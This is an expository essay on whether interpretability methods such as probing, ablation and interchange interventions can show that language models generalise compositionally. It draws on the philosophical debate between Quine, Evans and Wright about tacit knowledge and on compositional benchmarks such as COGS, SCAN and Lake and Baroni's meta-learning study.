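# Whether interpretability methods can establish compositional generalisation in neural language models

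## Compositional generalisation and how a network's insides are examined

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly by using knowledge of the parts and of how they combine. In a simple example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person who knows what "the kitten sleeps" means, and how "puppy" relates to "kitten", also knows what "the puppy sleeps" means. Philosophers and linguists have long studied this ability in people, and machine learning researchers now test for it in neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. These models often get new combinations right, but they can reach a right answer in more than one way. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, offers a second source of evidence about how a model reached its answer.

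### The principle of compositionality

The principle behind this ability is compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes as its reference point the formulation that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what it means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* adds that the meaning depends on nothing else, so a speaker's intentions or an earlier remark cannot directly change what a sentence means. The usual argument for the principle is that speakers understand sentences they have never met, so they must work from something they already know, and the plausible candidates are the words and the grammar. This is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, because the observed behaviour does not entail compositionality.

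*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two readings of the principle of compositionality. The first is a claim about language, that the meanings of a sentence's words and their arrangement determine the sentence's meaning. The second is a claim about psychology, that people who use the language work out what a sentence means by combining the meanings of its words. The first can be true when the second is false. For example, a tourist who has memorised two hundred Hungarian sentences from a phrase book is speaking a compositional language, but doesn't work out the meanings of those sentences from their words. The philosopher Gareth Evans made the point with a toy language of a hundred sentences, which a compositional theory and a plain list describe equally well. The second reading is the one in dispute for neural networks, because a compositional grammar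 of English doesn't show how a network gets from an English sentence to its output.

In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) distinguishes the compositionality of a model's internal structure from that of the function it computes. A network may give exactly the outputs that composition would give even if nobody can find components inside it that correspond to words. Duneau defines compositional generalisation in terms of the function. Let S be a set of sentences on which the model agrees with the correct answers, and let S* be every sentence that can be built from the same words and rules. The model generalises compositionally if its agreement on S ensures its agreement on S*. This definition depends on the chosen grammar, which determines which sentences are in S*. It also leaves out how the model reaches its answers, which is what the ordinary idea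 of "using what one knows of the parts" is about.

### Three routes to a right answer

Russin and colleagues use the example of a system that has learned the commands "dax", "flug" and "flug twice", and then meets "dax twice". The system could apply a rule to the parts, finding the action for the verb and performing it two times. It could also look up the whole command in a table of stored cases, if it is there. With a model trained on much of the internet, one can seldom be sure that a test case was not already stored. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) criticise older tests of compositional generalisation for this reason, since their sentences probably resemble material in the training text.

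The remaining possibility is a partial regularity, a shortcut that works in many cases and fails in others. A system might have learned that "twice" doubles the output when the verb stands for a single action. It would get "dax twice" right but make mistakes on longer commands. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a network that had to infer small artificial grammars from examples. One rule swapped the order of two arguments. On inputs of seven symbols, the network was right 74–78% of the time when one argument was a single symbol, and 36–51% when both were longer. Since total length was the same, a system that simply swapped whatever filled the two slots would not be expected to do so much worse when both arguments were longer.

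A rule and a table, by contrast, can agree on every input anyone has tried. Ten verbs and four adverbs make forty commands. A rule with fourteen word entries can give the same forty outputs as a table with forty rows, so repeating the tests will not tell them apart. Philosophers call such systems extensionally equivalent over that range. An eleventh verb would distinguish this table from the rule, since the table has no row for it, but a sceptic can always propose a larger table that already includes that verb.

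People can say too many different things for a model to memorise them all, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes, so a pure lookup table is a poor hypothesis about a model that converses freely. The serious alternative to compositional generalisation is that the model has learned many partial regularities and stored some individual cases. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue from a survey of interpretability findings that language models use both rule-like mechanisms and cruder shortcuts at the same time.

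### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that the lists for related words differ in regular ways. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a well-known early system in which subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result closest to "queen".

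The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each token has a running list of numbers, called its residual stream, and each layer adds to it through two kinds of component.

- **Attention heads** move information between positions. A head computes three lists at each position: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the correspondingly weighted average of the values. In "the kitten that chased the dog sleeps", a head working at "sleeps" might give most of its weight to "kitten".
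- **Feedforward layers**, also called MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron), work on one position at a time. They expand the list, pass it through a function that suppresses weak signals, and shrink it again. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as combining features ("Golden Gate" with "Bridge") and adding associated facts ("in San Francisco").

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for each possible next token. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each head does by adjusting the model's weights until its predictions improve.

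Those adjusted numbers are the weights, and they stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. Whatever a network has stored, whether a rule or a table, is in its weights, and its activations show how it handles a particular sentence.

### Distributed representation

It would be convenient if each word or concept had a unit of its own. Usually it does not. In a distributed representation a pattern over many units codes each item, and each unit helps to code several items. Three units suffice for an example:

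| Item | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| puppy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| chair | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No single unit identifies "kitten", since unit 1, for example, is on for both the kitten and the puppy. But adding units 1 and 2 and subtracting unit 3 gives 2 for the kitten and 0 for the other two items. This weighted sum defines a direction in the space of activations, and many researchers work from the hypothesis that language models represent concepts as such directions. Switching off unit 1 would damage both "kitten" and "puppy", which suggests why the effects of removing single units can be hard to interpret.

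A network can also hold more items than it has units. If a fourth item, "toy", has the pattern 1, 1, 1, the kitten sum comes to 1 for a toy, which is a weak false signal. Beckmann and Queloz call such false signals interference, and they call holding more items than units superposition. Interference is tolerable when most concepts are absent from any given text, because the false signals are then few and weak enough to filter out.

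### Ways of looking inside

Researchers use probing to find out what information they can decode from a network's activations. They collect activations on many labelled inputs and train a small separate model, the probe, to predict the label from them. In Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, linear probes did badly when trained to label discs as black or white, but recovered the whole board almost perfectly when trained to label them as "mine" or "yours". So a failed probe may mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong variable.

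Ablation removes or neutralises part of a network to see which outputs get worse. Beckmann and Queloz describe its use on a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round as hours do on a clock. During training, the network first memorised its examples and later reached nearly perfect accuracy on sums it had not seen. At various stages, the experimenters disabled the components that seemed to carry out the general method, to measure how well the network did from memory alone. They then disabled everything else to test the general method by itself. They found that the general method formed before the memorised answers faded.

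An interchange intervention replaces a network's activation on one input with the activation recorded on another. For example, a researcher might record the activations at some site while the network processes "flug twice", then insert them at the same site while it processes "dax twice". If that site encodes which verb appeared, and the rest of the network combines the verb with "twice", the output should change from two daxes to two flugs. The researcher states this prediction beforehand and compares it with the actual output.

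Weight editing alters the network's stored numbers, so the change affects every later input. In Beckmann and Queloz's idealised picture, a single large weight links a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature, and reducing that weight should change answers that draw on the link. Real networks spread such links over many weights. A successful edit shows that the behaviour can be changed at that place, but not that it originally came from there.

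Circuit analysis aims to identify all the components that produce a behaviour and what each contributes. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose "Michael Jordan" occurs early in a text and "Michael" appears again later. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the preceding token, "Michael", to the representation of "Jordan". At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer attends to "Jordan" because that information matches the current token, and raises the probability that "Jordan" comes next. The circuit does the same for random tokens, so it needs no stored list of names. Copying falls short of composition, but the example shows how a transformer can implement a procedure that doesn't depend on the particular tokens involved.

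### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe can read every unit at its site, but the next layer of the network may use only some of them. In the three-unit example, if the next layer takes input only from unit 1, it can tell animals from chairs but not a kitten from a puppy, although a probe separates the kitten from the puppy without error. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can also score well by memorising which word has which label, so researchers run control tasks with random labels to see how much of the score memorising could explain.

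In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information from BERT, an early Google language model, to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it found, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing. Before erasure, probes could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut it from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. The researchers suggest that phrase boundaries may still have mattered in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the place in the network where they were erased.

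Newer models show the same gap between decoding and use. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that encode what belongs to what. To test one, they gave a model "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether Germany now scored higher. For the classification of organisms in Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions gave the right category 80% of the time but changed the prediction as intended only 12% of the time. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. How well decoding predicts use therefore has to be measured for each model.

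Probe results and model answers can also differ on composition. Dhar and colleagues asked language models about phrases such as "small elephant", which implies "elephant" and "animal" but not "small animal". Probes recovered the right inferences at better than chance throughout, but the models' answers were erratic and often got worse with size or further training. The researchers ran no interventions, and they note that probing does not determine whether a model uses what the probe finds.

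A low probe score also does not prove that a site is unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in transformers that count objects in images, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

### What "establish" could mean

The strictest standard is a proof, based on the network's weights, that it correctly combines the parts of every sentence the grammar allows. No number of experiments on samples can provide this proof. Duneau notes that it is generally hard to show that two functions are equivalent, and a large language model is an unusually complicated function.

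A more modest aim is to find evidence that favours the compositional hypothesis over a rival, meaning evidence that is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is. Forty right answers on forty commands are equally probable under the rule and under the full table, so they favour neither. An intervention can favour one of them if the two predict different results. The choice of rival matters, because an experiment that rules out a table may not rule out partial regularities. Willkomm and colleagues argue that the strongest evidence would be an explicit grammar that is recovered from the network's internal computations and matches the network's predictions. They do not consider it enough to find circuits for individual tasks.

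One can also aim to show only that a network composes over a stated range of inputs. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 pairs of numbers, few enough that one can check them all. Ranges in language are larger, and accuracy can fall sharply just outside them. Willkomm and colleagues' transformer, trained on inputs of up to eight symbols, answered 64.5% of new queries correctly at eight symbols and 16.3% at nine.

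## Evans's test: can evidence decide between two theories of meaning?

Philosophers debated the problem of the rule and the table decades before today's language models, when they were arguing about grammar. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers have rules of grammar unconsciously in mind, and that linguists should find those rules. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker follows, and what could make it true that the speaker follows one set rather than another if both fit everything the speaker does.

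### Quine's challenge

Quine imagines two grammars of English that generate exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only half of them. A rule fits behaviour if it truly describes it. A rule guides behaviour if it causes it, and Quine allows this only where people know the rule and can state it. By that standard neither grammar guides native speakers of English. Both grammars only fit their speech, as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* has a similar example of a cyclist, who can round a corner without knowing the equations that describe her movements.

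Chomsky wanted something in between, rules that guide speakers who cannot state them. Quine agreed that speakers must have some unconscious and repeatable way of building sentences, because nobody could learn an unlimited number of them one at a time. But he objected to the further claim that speakers have one such system rather than another that yields the same sentences.

Suppose one grammar divides the sentence "ABC" into "AB" and "C", and the other divides it into "A" and "BC". A linguist could ask native speakers which division is right, but Quine replies that we do not yet understand that question. He argues that the claim that one division is right makes sense only if it is connected to something speakers would do in observable circumstances, beyond accepting the same sentences as well formed. He suggests that they might accept certain transformations or inferences and not others,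 but does not develop the suggestion.

Quine argues that talk of unconscious rules adds something only if there are rival grammars that differ from each other and are about equally manageable. Most rivals to a good grammar would be far too complicated to use. If simplicity always settled the choice, linguists could go on choosing the simplest grammar that fits, as they always had, without appealing to unconscious rules.

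Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, point out that Quine may be asking either how there could be evidence for one grammar over an equivalent one, or whether there actually is any. The first question is easy to answer. In some possible world, people under hypnosis write down the grammar they use, but that isn't evidence about people in the actual world. Barber (2003), in *Introduction*, notes that many critics accused Quine of inferring from a lack of evidence that the idea is incoherent, and that he was more conciliatory when he wrote about it in 1975.

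### A language of a hundred sentences

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans took up the challenge and applied it to meaning instead of grammar. Wright (1986) sets out Evans's example in detail in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, as in "Fa", so there are a hundred sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while the predicate "F" means bald and "G" means happy.

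The list theory has a separate axiom for each sentence:

- The axiom for "Fa": it is true if and only if John is bald.
- The axiom for "Ga": it is true if and only if John is happy.
- The axiom for "Fb": it is true if and only if Harry is bald.
- (and 97 more)

The structured theory has 21 axioms, of which these are examples:

- "a" denotes John. (There are ten axioms like this, one for each name.)
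- An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald. (There are ten of these too, one for each predicate.)
- Put a predicate together with a name, and the resulting sentence is true if and only if whatever the name denotes satisfies the predicate. (This is the only axiom of its kind.)

To find out what "Fa" means from the list theory, one looks up its axiom. From the structured theory one has to derive it:

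1. By the axiom about coupling, "Fa" is true if and only if the object that "a" denotes satisfies "F".
2. "a" denotes John, so "Fa" is true if and only if John satisfies "F".
3. An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald, so "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

Both theories give the same result for all hundred sentences in the language, so they are extensionally equivalent. The language has only ten predicates, and the theories cannot be tested on a new one. A structured theory needs only 20 axioms if each predicate's axiom includes the rule of combination. The axiom for "F" would then be that "F" coupled with a name is true if and only if the object the name denotes is bald.

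Knowing one of these theories tacitly, that is, without being able to state it, requires more than being disposed to judge as the theory implies. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter that applies Evans's ideas to pictures, explains why. If that disposition were enough, anyone who understands the hundred sentences would tacitly know both theories, because she judges as both imply.

Evans therefore asked for a disposition for each word. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if she has a disposition that covers every predicate whose condition she tacitly knows. When she hears such a predicate combined with "a", the disposition leads her to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John meets the predicate's condition. The definition for predicates has the same form, with any name in place of any predicate.

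A speaker who has memorised the list still seems to qualify, since she too gets every sentence with "a" in it right. So Evans added that he meant dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense. Here, that means a single underlying state that helps to cause all ten judgements about sentences containing "a". A speaker who tacitly knows the structured theory has twenty such states, one for each word. Two of them help to cause her reaction to each sentence, and each state helps to cause her reactions to ten sentences. A speaker who tacitly knows the list theory has a hundred states, each of which causes her reaction to only one sentence.

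This gives some content to the middle ground that Quine distrusted. As with the Danish schoolboys, the difference between two speakers is causal, but neither has to be able to state a rule.

### Evidence from learning and from loss

Suppose a speaker understands the ninety sentences formed from nine names and ten predicates. She then meets a tenth name, "j", in the single sentence "Fj", and learns that the sentence is true if and only if Mary is bald. If she has a state for each word, she now has one for "j" that can combine with her ten existing predicate states, so she should understand the other nine sentences containing "j" without further teaching. If she instead has a list of whole sentences and their meanings, she has only added one entry, which gives us no reason to expect her to understand the other nine.

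The difference grows if she starts from nothing. Ten sentences are enough to include every word once ("Fa", "Gb", "Hc" and so on). A learner with a state for each word could understand all hundred sentences after learning those ten, provided she could tell what each word contributed, while a learner who acquired the list entry by entry would have to be taught all hundred.

Success on the nine untaught sentences is good evidence that she is not that kind of learner, but she might still have worked out the nine new meanings when she first met "j" and stored each separately. She would then have learned the meanings by composition but would now understand the sentences by looking up what she stored. Failure is also ambiguous, since one sentence may have been too little for her to tell whom "j" denotes.

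Loss of understanding is more direct evidence of how a speaker understands sentences now. If illness or injury destroys the state for "a" in a speaker who has a state for each word, the speaker stops understanding the ten sentences that contain "a". Losing the states for both "a" and "F" affects nineteen sentences, because "Fa" contains both words. A speaker who has a list loses only one sentence when one state is destroyed. Ablation applies a version of this test to networks.

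A list could also lose ten sentences that happen to share a word, but this would be very unlikely. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from a hundred, and only twenty of them give ten sentences that all share a name or all share a predicate. If ten entries failed at random, the odds against such a pattern would be more than 800 billion to one. This calculation assumes that entries fail independently, which may not be true. The philosopher Martin Davies later described a list whose entries fail together for reasons unconnected with meaning, and added a test based on how speakers revise what they take a word to mean.

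The two theories are not the only candidates. A speaker could handle five of the names by composition and have memorised the fifty sentences that contain the other five. Her theory would have 66 axioms (five for names, ten for predicates, one for coupling and fifty for sentences) and would give the same hundred results. If she lost her state for "F", she would lose five sentences, not ten, but if she lost her state for one of the five compositional names, she would still lose ten. An investigator who tested only such a name would wrongly conclude that she had the fully structured theory. For language models, the serious rival to that theory is closer to this mixed speaker than to the pure list.

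Johnson and Lepore report that Evans also mentioned evidence from how people perceive the structure of sentences they hear. This is of little use for two-word sentences, which divide in only one way, but it could help with Quine's "ABC". If listeners consistently heard "AB" as a unit, that would support the grammar that treats it as one.

Evans thought that a causal explanation of comprehension, presumably from neurophysiology, would eventually allow us to "simply see" which theory was right. Wright thinks this gets the order of evidence backwards, because scientists would rely on patterns of learning and loss to choose between neurophysiological accounts. He adds that Evans does not explain when two neurophysiological states count as distinct. Both points also apply to neural networks. Researchers can read every activation in a network, which no one can do with a brain, but they still have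 to decide which patterns of activity count as a single state before they can say whether there are twenty states or a hundred.

### Wright's objections

Wright agrees that facts about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he mainly doubts whether they give any reason to adopt the structured theory. Suppose that damage does make a speaker lose competence with ten sentences at a time. One could keep the list theory and add the causal hypothesis that a single neurophysiological state is involved in the speaker's competence with every sentence containing "a". The list gives the meanings and the hypothesis explains the pattern of loss, so there seems to be nothing left for the axiom that "a" denotes John to explain.

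Much of Evans's test survives this objection. The list with Wright's added hypothesis implies the same shared states as the structured theory, so there is still a factual difference between a speaker with twenty states and one with a hundred, and the same evidence bears on it. Wright instead questions whether the shared states are about what words denote. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosophy blog post, his complaint is that the pattern may reveal sensitivity to syntax rather than semantics.

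The doubt is reasonable because a hearing problem could cause the same pattern of loss as forgetting whom "a" denotes. Someone who could no longer make out the sound of "a" would lose exactly the ten sentences that contain it, although she had forgotten nothing about John. Learning is harder to explain this way, because a state that merely registered the new word "j" would not enable the learner to understand that the nine untaught sentences are about Mary. Something in her must connect the word with Mary in all nine.

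The philosopher Alexander Miller defends the approach of Evans and Davies in *Tacit Knowledge*. According to the blog post, he replies to Wright that a theory is a theory of meaning if the conditions for accepting it ensure that it yields the meanings of sentences, whatever its axioms are ostensibly about. This fairly answers the charge that a theory chosen for its match with causal structure must be about syntax, because the theory must also give the right truth condition for every sentence. It less clearly answers the doubt about the states themselves, because a theory can yield correct meanings and match the pattern of causes even if the state that corresponds to "a" only recognises a word.

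Wright next objects that the structured theory has 21 axioms, but Evans gives the speaker only 20 states. No state corresponds to the axiom about coupling. A speaker with Evans's dispositions for names and predicates is already disposed to interpret couplings correctly, so a further disposition would add nothing. Yet without that axiom the theory cannot yield the meaning of any sentence. Wright concludes that Evans has not given a satisfactory account of what the axioms describe.

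The version with 20 axioms restores the match because it has no separate axiom about combining words. But the tests described so far provide little evidence for it over the version with 21. If a speaker did have a separate state for combining words, losing that state would mean losing all hundred sentences at once, but many other kinds of damage would have the same effect.

Wright also objects that Evans's definitions are circular, because they explain knowing a name partly in terms of knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate partly in terms of knowing names. He concedes that this reflects something true, since we understand a name by being able to understand sentences that combine it with other words we understand. But he still wants an account of a disposition to specify when it will show itself without presupposing other dispositions of the same family. *Interpreting Images* avoids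 the problem because it follows a definition from Davies that applies to a whole theory at once, so it doesn't have to define knowledge of each word separately.

Another complaint concerns method. If Evans is right, philosophers need data on how people learn and lose words before they can say which categories of word the dispositions involve. Yet they had used no such data and had more or less assumed the categories of the logician Gottlob Frege. Wright admits that this may show only that they had not absorbed the right account of their project. The warning is useful to anyone who examines a network, because the researcher's categories may not be the ones that matter. The black-and-white probes of Othello-GPT failed for this reason.

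Wright bases his own proposal on an analogy with homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way home, a theorist could write a program that uses what the bird can sense to work out what it should fly towards. Scientists could then investigate how the pigeon's body carries out that program, without supposing that the pigeon knows the theory. Similarly, a philosopher could devise a theory of meaning without empirical research and leave others to find out how speakers embody it. Wright sees no reason why there should be exactly one physical state for each axiom, and he admits that someone still has to explain what it is to "embody" information.

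Miller argues, with good reason, that this proposal presupposes the account of Evans and Davies and so cannot replace it. Many programs would send a pigeon home by the same route, so the claim that the bird embodies a particular one is about what goes on inside it and needs the kind of evidence Evans described. Wright's point about one state per axiom is harder to dismiss. If several words share the same physical resources, damage may slightly weaken a speaker's understanding of many sentences instead of removing ten and leaving the rest intact, even if the speaker does understand sentences compositionally.

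### Is tacit knowledge knowledge?

Evans denied that the states behind the axioms are beliefs. Wright retells his argument with a rat that has been sick after eating a certain food and now avoids it. A person who believed the food was poisonous could use that belief in many ways, depending on what else she believed and wanted. She could keep the food away from her family or feed it to them, take small daily doses to build up resistance, or take a larger dose to get out of an obligation. The rat only stays away from the food, so although we might casually say it believes the food is poisonous, this adds nothing to saying that the food made it sick and it now avoids it.

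A speaker's grasp of the axiom that "a" denotes John is like the rat's state in this respect. It helps her understand sentences containing "a", and it seems no desire would lead her to use it for anything else. In a passage quoted in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Evans writes that such a state is "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs". The speaker's knowledge of what a whole sentence means is different, because she can use it to lie, agree or keep a tactful silence.

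One objection is that some ordinary knowledge also has few uses. The philosopher John Campbell gave the example of knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright replies that the test is whether a person's behaviour would vary with her other beliefs and desires, and knowledge of a plot easily passes it.

Johnson and Lepore describe a similar argument from Stephen Stich. Suppose you tacitly "believe" that a certain kind of noun phrase obeys rule R, and a theorist convinces you that you will receive a million dollars if such phrases obey R. You don't conclude that you will receive the money, as you would at once from two ordinary beliefs, because the grammatical state doesn't combine with your other beliefs.

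Barber lists philosophers who regard such states as plain knowledge, as belief that falls short of knowledge, or as neither. Chomsky introduced the verb "cognize" for the speaker's relation to a grammar. According to the blog post, evidence about learning, loss and revision can narrow down which theory matches a speaker's internal states, but the match "isn't any form of knowledge" because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts. Evans's tests do not depend on which view is right, because they concern which states cause which judgements. An investigator can apply them to a system without deciding whether it knows or believes anything.

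Other philosophers think that speakers have real knowledge of what words mean. Weiss (2004), in *Knowledge of Meaning*, defends this view against Evans's argument and calls the knowledge implicit, meaning that it is a genuine attitude that speakers may be unable to put into words. Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues that speakers have rational access to semantic facts and principles, and that this knowledge is part of what makes them competent.

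Johnson and Lepore give a reason for wanting more than a causal explanation of understanding. When you tell someone "It's raining", she comes to believe that you said it is raining. If states that are not beliefs merely caused this belief, it might be reliable, but she would have no reason for it that she could recognise as her own. Evans can partly answer this, because on his account her judgement about what the whole sentence means can be a belief and can serve as her reason. But the word-level states can explain how she came to that judgement without giving her a reason for it.

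## What success on new combinations shows without looking inside

Researchers can run Evans's learning test on a neural network by leaving certain combinations of words out of the training data, checking that every word in them still appears elsewhere in it, and then asking the trained network about the missing combinations. Russin and colleagues note that this closely resembles Evans's own proposal. The missing combinations correspond to the nine untaught sentences for the speaker who had met the name "j" only once.

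This approach has several advantages. Philosophers and linguists introduced composition to explain a behaviour, speakers' understanding of sentences they have never met, so behaviour is the natural place to look for it. The tester doesn't have to decide which patterns of activity inside the network count as a single state, which was one of Wright's difficulties with Evans. People can also take the same test, so their results can be compared directly with the network's. Russin and colleagues conclude that behaviour is enough to settle whether networks can match human generalisation, but they would look inside to find out whether a network that succeeds is merely implementing a traditional symbol-processing system.

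### How to withhold a combination

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests networks trained to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The training data contains the noun "hedgehog" in only one sentence, as the subject, along with thousands of sentences in which other nouns are subjects or objects. The test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where "hedgehog" is the object. A network could translate this sentence by combining what it had learned about "hedgehog" with what it had learned about objects, but not by recalling a whole sentence from training. COGS has 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 test sentences for each. The networks got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16–35% of those with new combinations.

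Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced an older test, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). SCAN turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In its best-known version, the training data contains "jump" only on its own, and the networks are tested on commands such as "jump twice". According to Russin and colleagues, the original networks scored about 1.2% on this version. Millière reports that many later transformers did well on such datasets, so both tests are now mainly of historical interest.

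A low score on a test of this kind can be hard to interpret. In the COGS training data, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects, and the test uses them to modify subjects. A learner could conclude that such phrases belong only with objects. That conclusion would be wrong about English, but nothing in the training data would contradict it. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argue in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that the wide differences in scores between COGS tasks reflect deep properties of the tasks.

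Which networks do best also depends on the test. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) compared six modelling approaches on 18 ways of withholding combinations and found that their ranking varied between datasets. Whether datasets came from the same source predicted the rankings better than whether they used the same idea of compositionality.

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) responded to such confusion by separating five questions: whether a network recombines known parts, handles longer inputs, composes locally or globally, gives the same answer when a synonym replaces a word, and favours rules or exceptions while learning. They also point out that the principle of compositionality alone excludes very little. The list theory, for example, formally satisfies it by treating every sentence as a single part with its own meaning.

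### Learning from a hundred thousand small languages

The best-known claim of success is in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023). Meta-learning means training a network on many small learning tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Lake and Baroni called their version meta-learning for compositionality.

Each task is an episode with its own invented language. In one episode, "dax" might mean red and "lug" blue, while "fep" means "repeat the previous colour three times" and "kiki" means "swap what is on either side". So "dax fep" produces red, red, red, and "dax kiki lug" produces blue, red. In the next episode, "dax" might mean green or "swap". The network receives 14 worked examples and a new command as a single input, and has to produce the right sequence of colours without ever seeing the rules.

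Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 such episodes, each with four colour words and three function words. They then froze the weights, so anything the network learns about a new language must be in its activations.

This design rules out the simplest kind of memorising. There are 2,721,600 ways to assign nine invented words to four of the six colours and a given set of three rules, far more than the number of training episodes. A table with one row per training episode would have no entry for nearly all of these assignments.

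On one such language, 25 people gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled from its possible answers. It made no mistakes when they took only its most probable answers. A version of the method also cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. Lake and Baroni claimed to have met the challenge of Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks lack this ability.

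They also said that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes and should not be expected to work otherwise. The network got every item wrong on the SCAN test with longer outputs and on the three kinds of COGS sentence with new structures.

### Harder tests of the same method

Willkomm and colleagues re-examined this method and distinguish three levels of evidence. Benchmark evidence is accuracy on new questions drawn in the same way as the training questions. To get behavioural evidence, researchers change the questions systematically, for example by making them longer or changing the form of a rule, and check whether the network still applies the rules it was shown. Grammar-level evidence, the strongest, is an explicit grammar recovered from the network's internal computations.

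At the first level, Willkomm and colleagues' copy of the transformer got 95.2% of 2,000 new commands correct. The commands came from 200 languages that were supposed to be new. But when the researchers ignored which word stood for what, they found that 178 of the 200 languages used a combination of three rule forms that had already occurred in training. Another 21 used a new combination of familiar rule forms, and only one contained a rule form that was not in training. So the benchmark mostly tested whether the network could attach new words to familiar rules. The average also mostly reflected easy commands. Accuracy was 74.0% when the outermost rule joined two strings of any length.

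At the second level the network did much worse, even on commands no longer than those it had trained on. As commands grew from two words to eight, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. This drop is too large to come from a rule-follower making independent slips at a constant rate per word, since 98.4% at two words would then imply about 94% at eight. Accuracy also declined on commands without function words, where the network only had to name several colours in order.

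In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested one of Lake and Baroni's own trained networks and found that its accuracy depended on details irrelevant to any rule. They wrote 100 random commands in the language that Lake and Baroni had given to people, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the commands and always wrong on 25. On another command, it was right 62% of the time if the new colour word meant green but only 16% if it meant yellow, although a rule for repeating or swapping colours should work equally well for both.

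The network could also learn a word that meant "repeat *n* times" for *n* from two to eight, but not for one or nine, which were outside its training. This matches the limit Lake and Baroni stated. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any rules of length four, and it could not reliably repeat something four times, although its training had covered three and five.

Willkomm and colleagues suggest that the network fills new words into patterns it has practised. When they paired a familiar arrangement of arguments with a familiar output pattern that had never gone with it in training, accuracy was 95%, about the same as for familiar pairings. But when they put the function word in an unfamiliar position, gave it three arguments or had it ignore one of its two arguments, accuracy fell to between 13% and 45%. In some of these cases the network couldn't reproduce the worked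 examples, so it may not have learned the rule at all.

Their results for chains of rules are harder to explain away, because everything in them was within the training range. They taught the transformer two function words in the same episode. The word *f* swaps what is on either side of it, and *g* keeps the order. With colours in place of the invented words, and *f* applying before *g*, the command "red *f* green *g* blue *f* yellow" should give yellow, green, blue, red. The transformer got no commands of this form right. In 80.5% of cases it answered as if all three function words were *f*, which here would give yellow, blue, green, red.

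The transformer got every command right that really did have *f* in all three places, so length was not the problem. It also had the abilities it needed. When Willkomm and colleagues tested the inner part of each command and the outer step separately, supplying the correct inner result for the outer step, the transformer got both right 98.8% of the time. On the corresponding chain of *g*, *f* and *g*, it got both parts right every time but the whole command right only 2.6% of the time.

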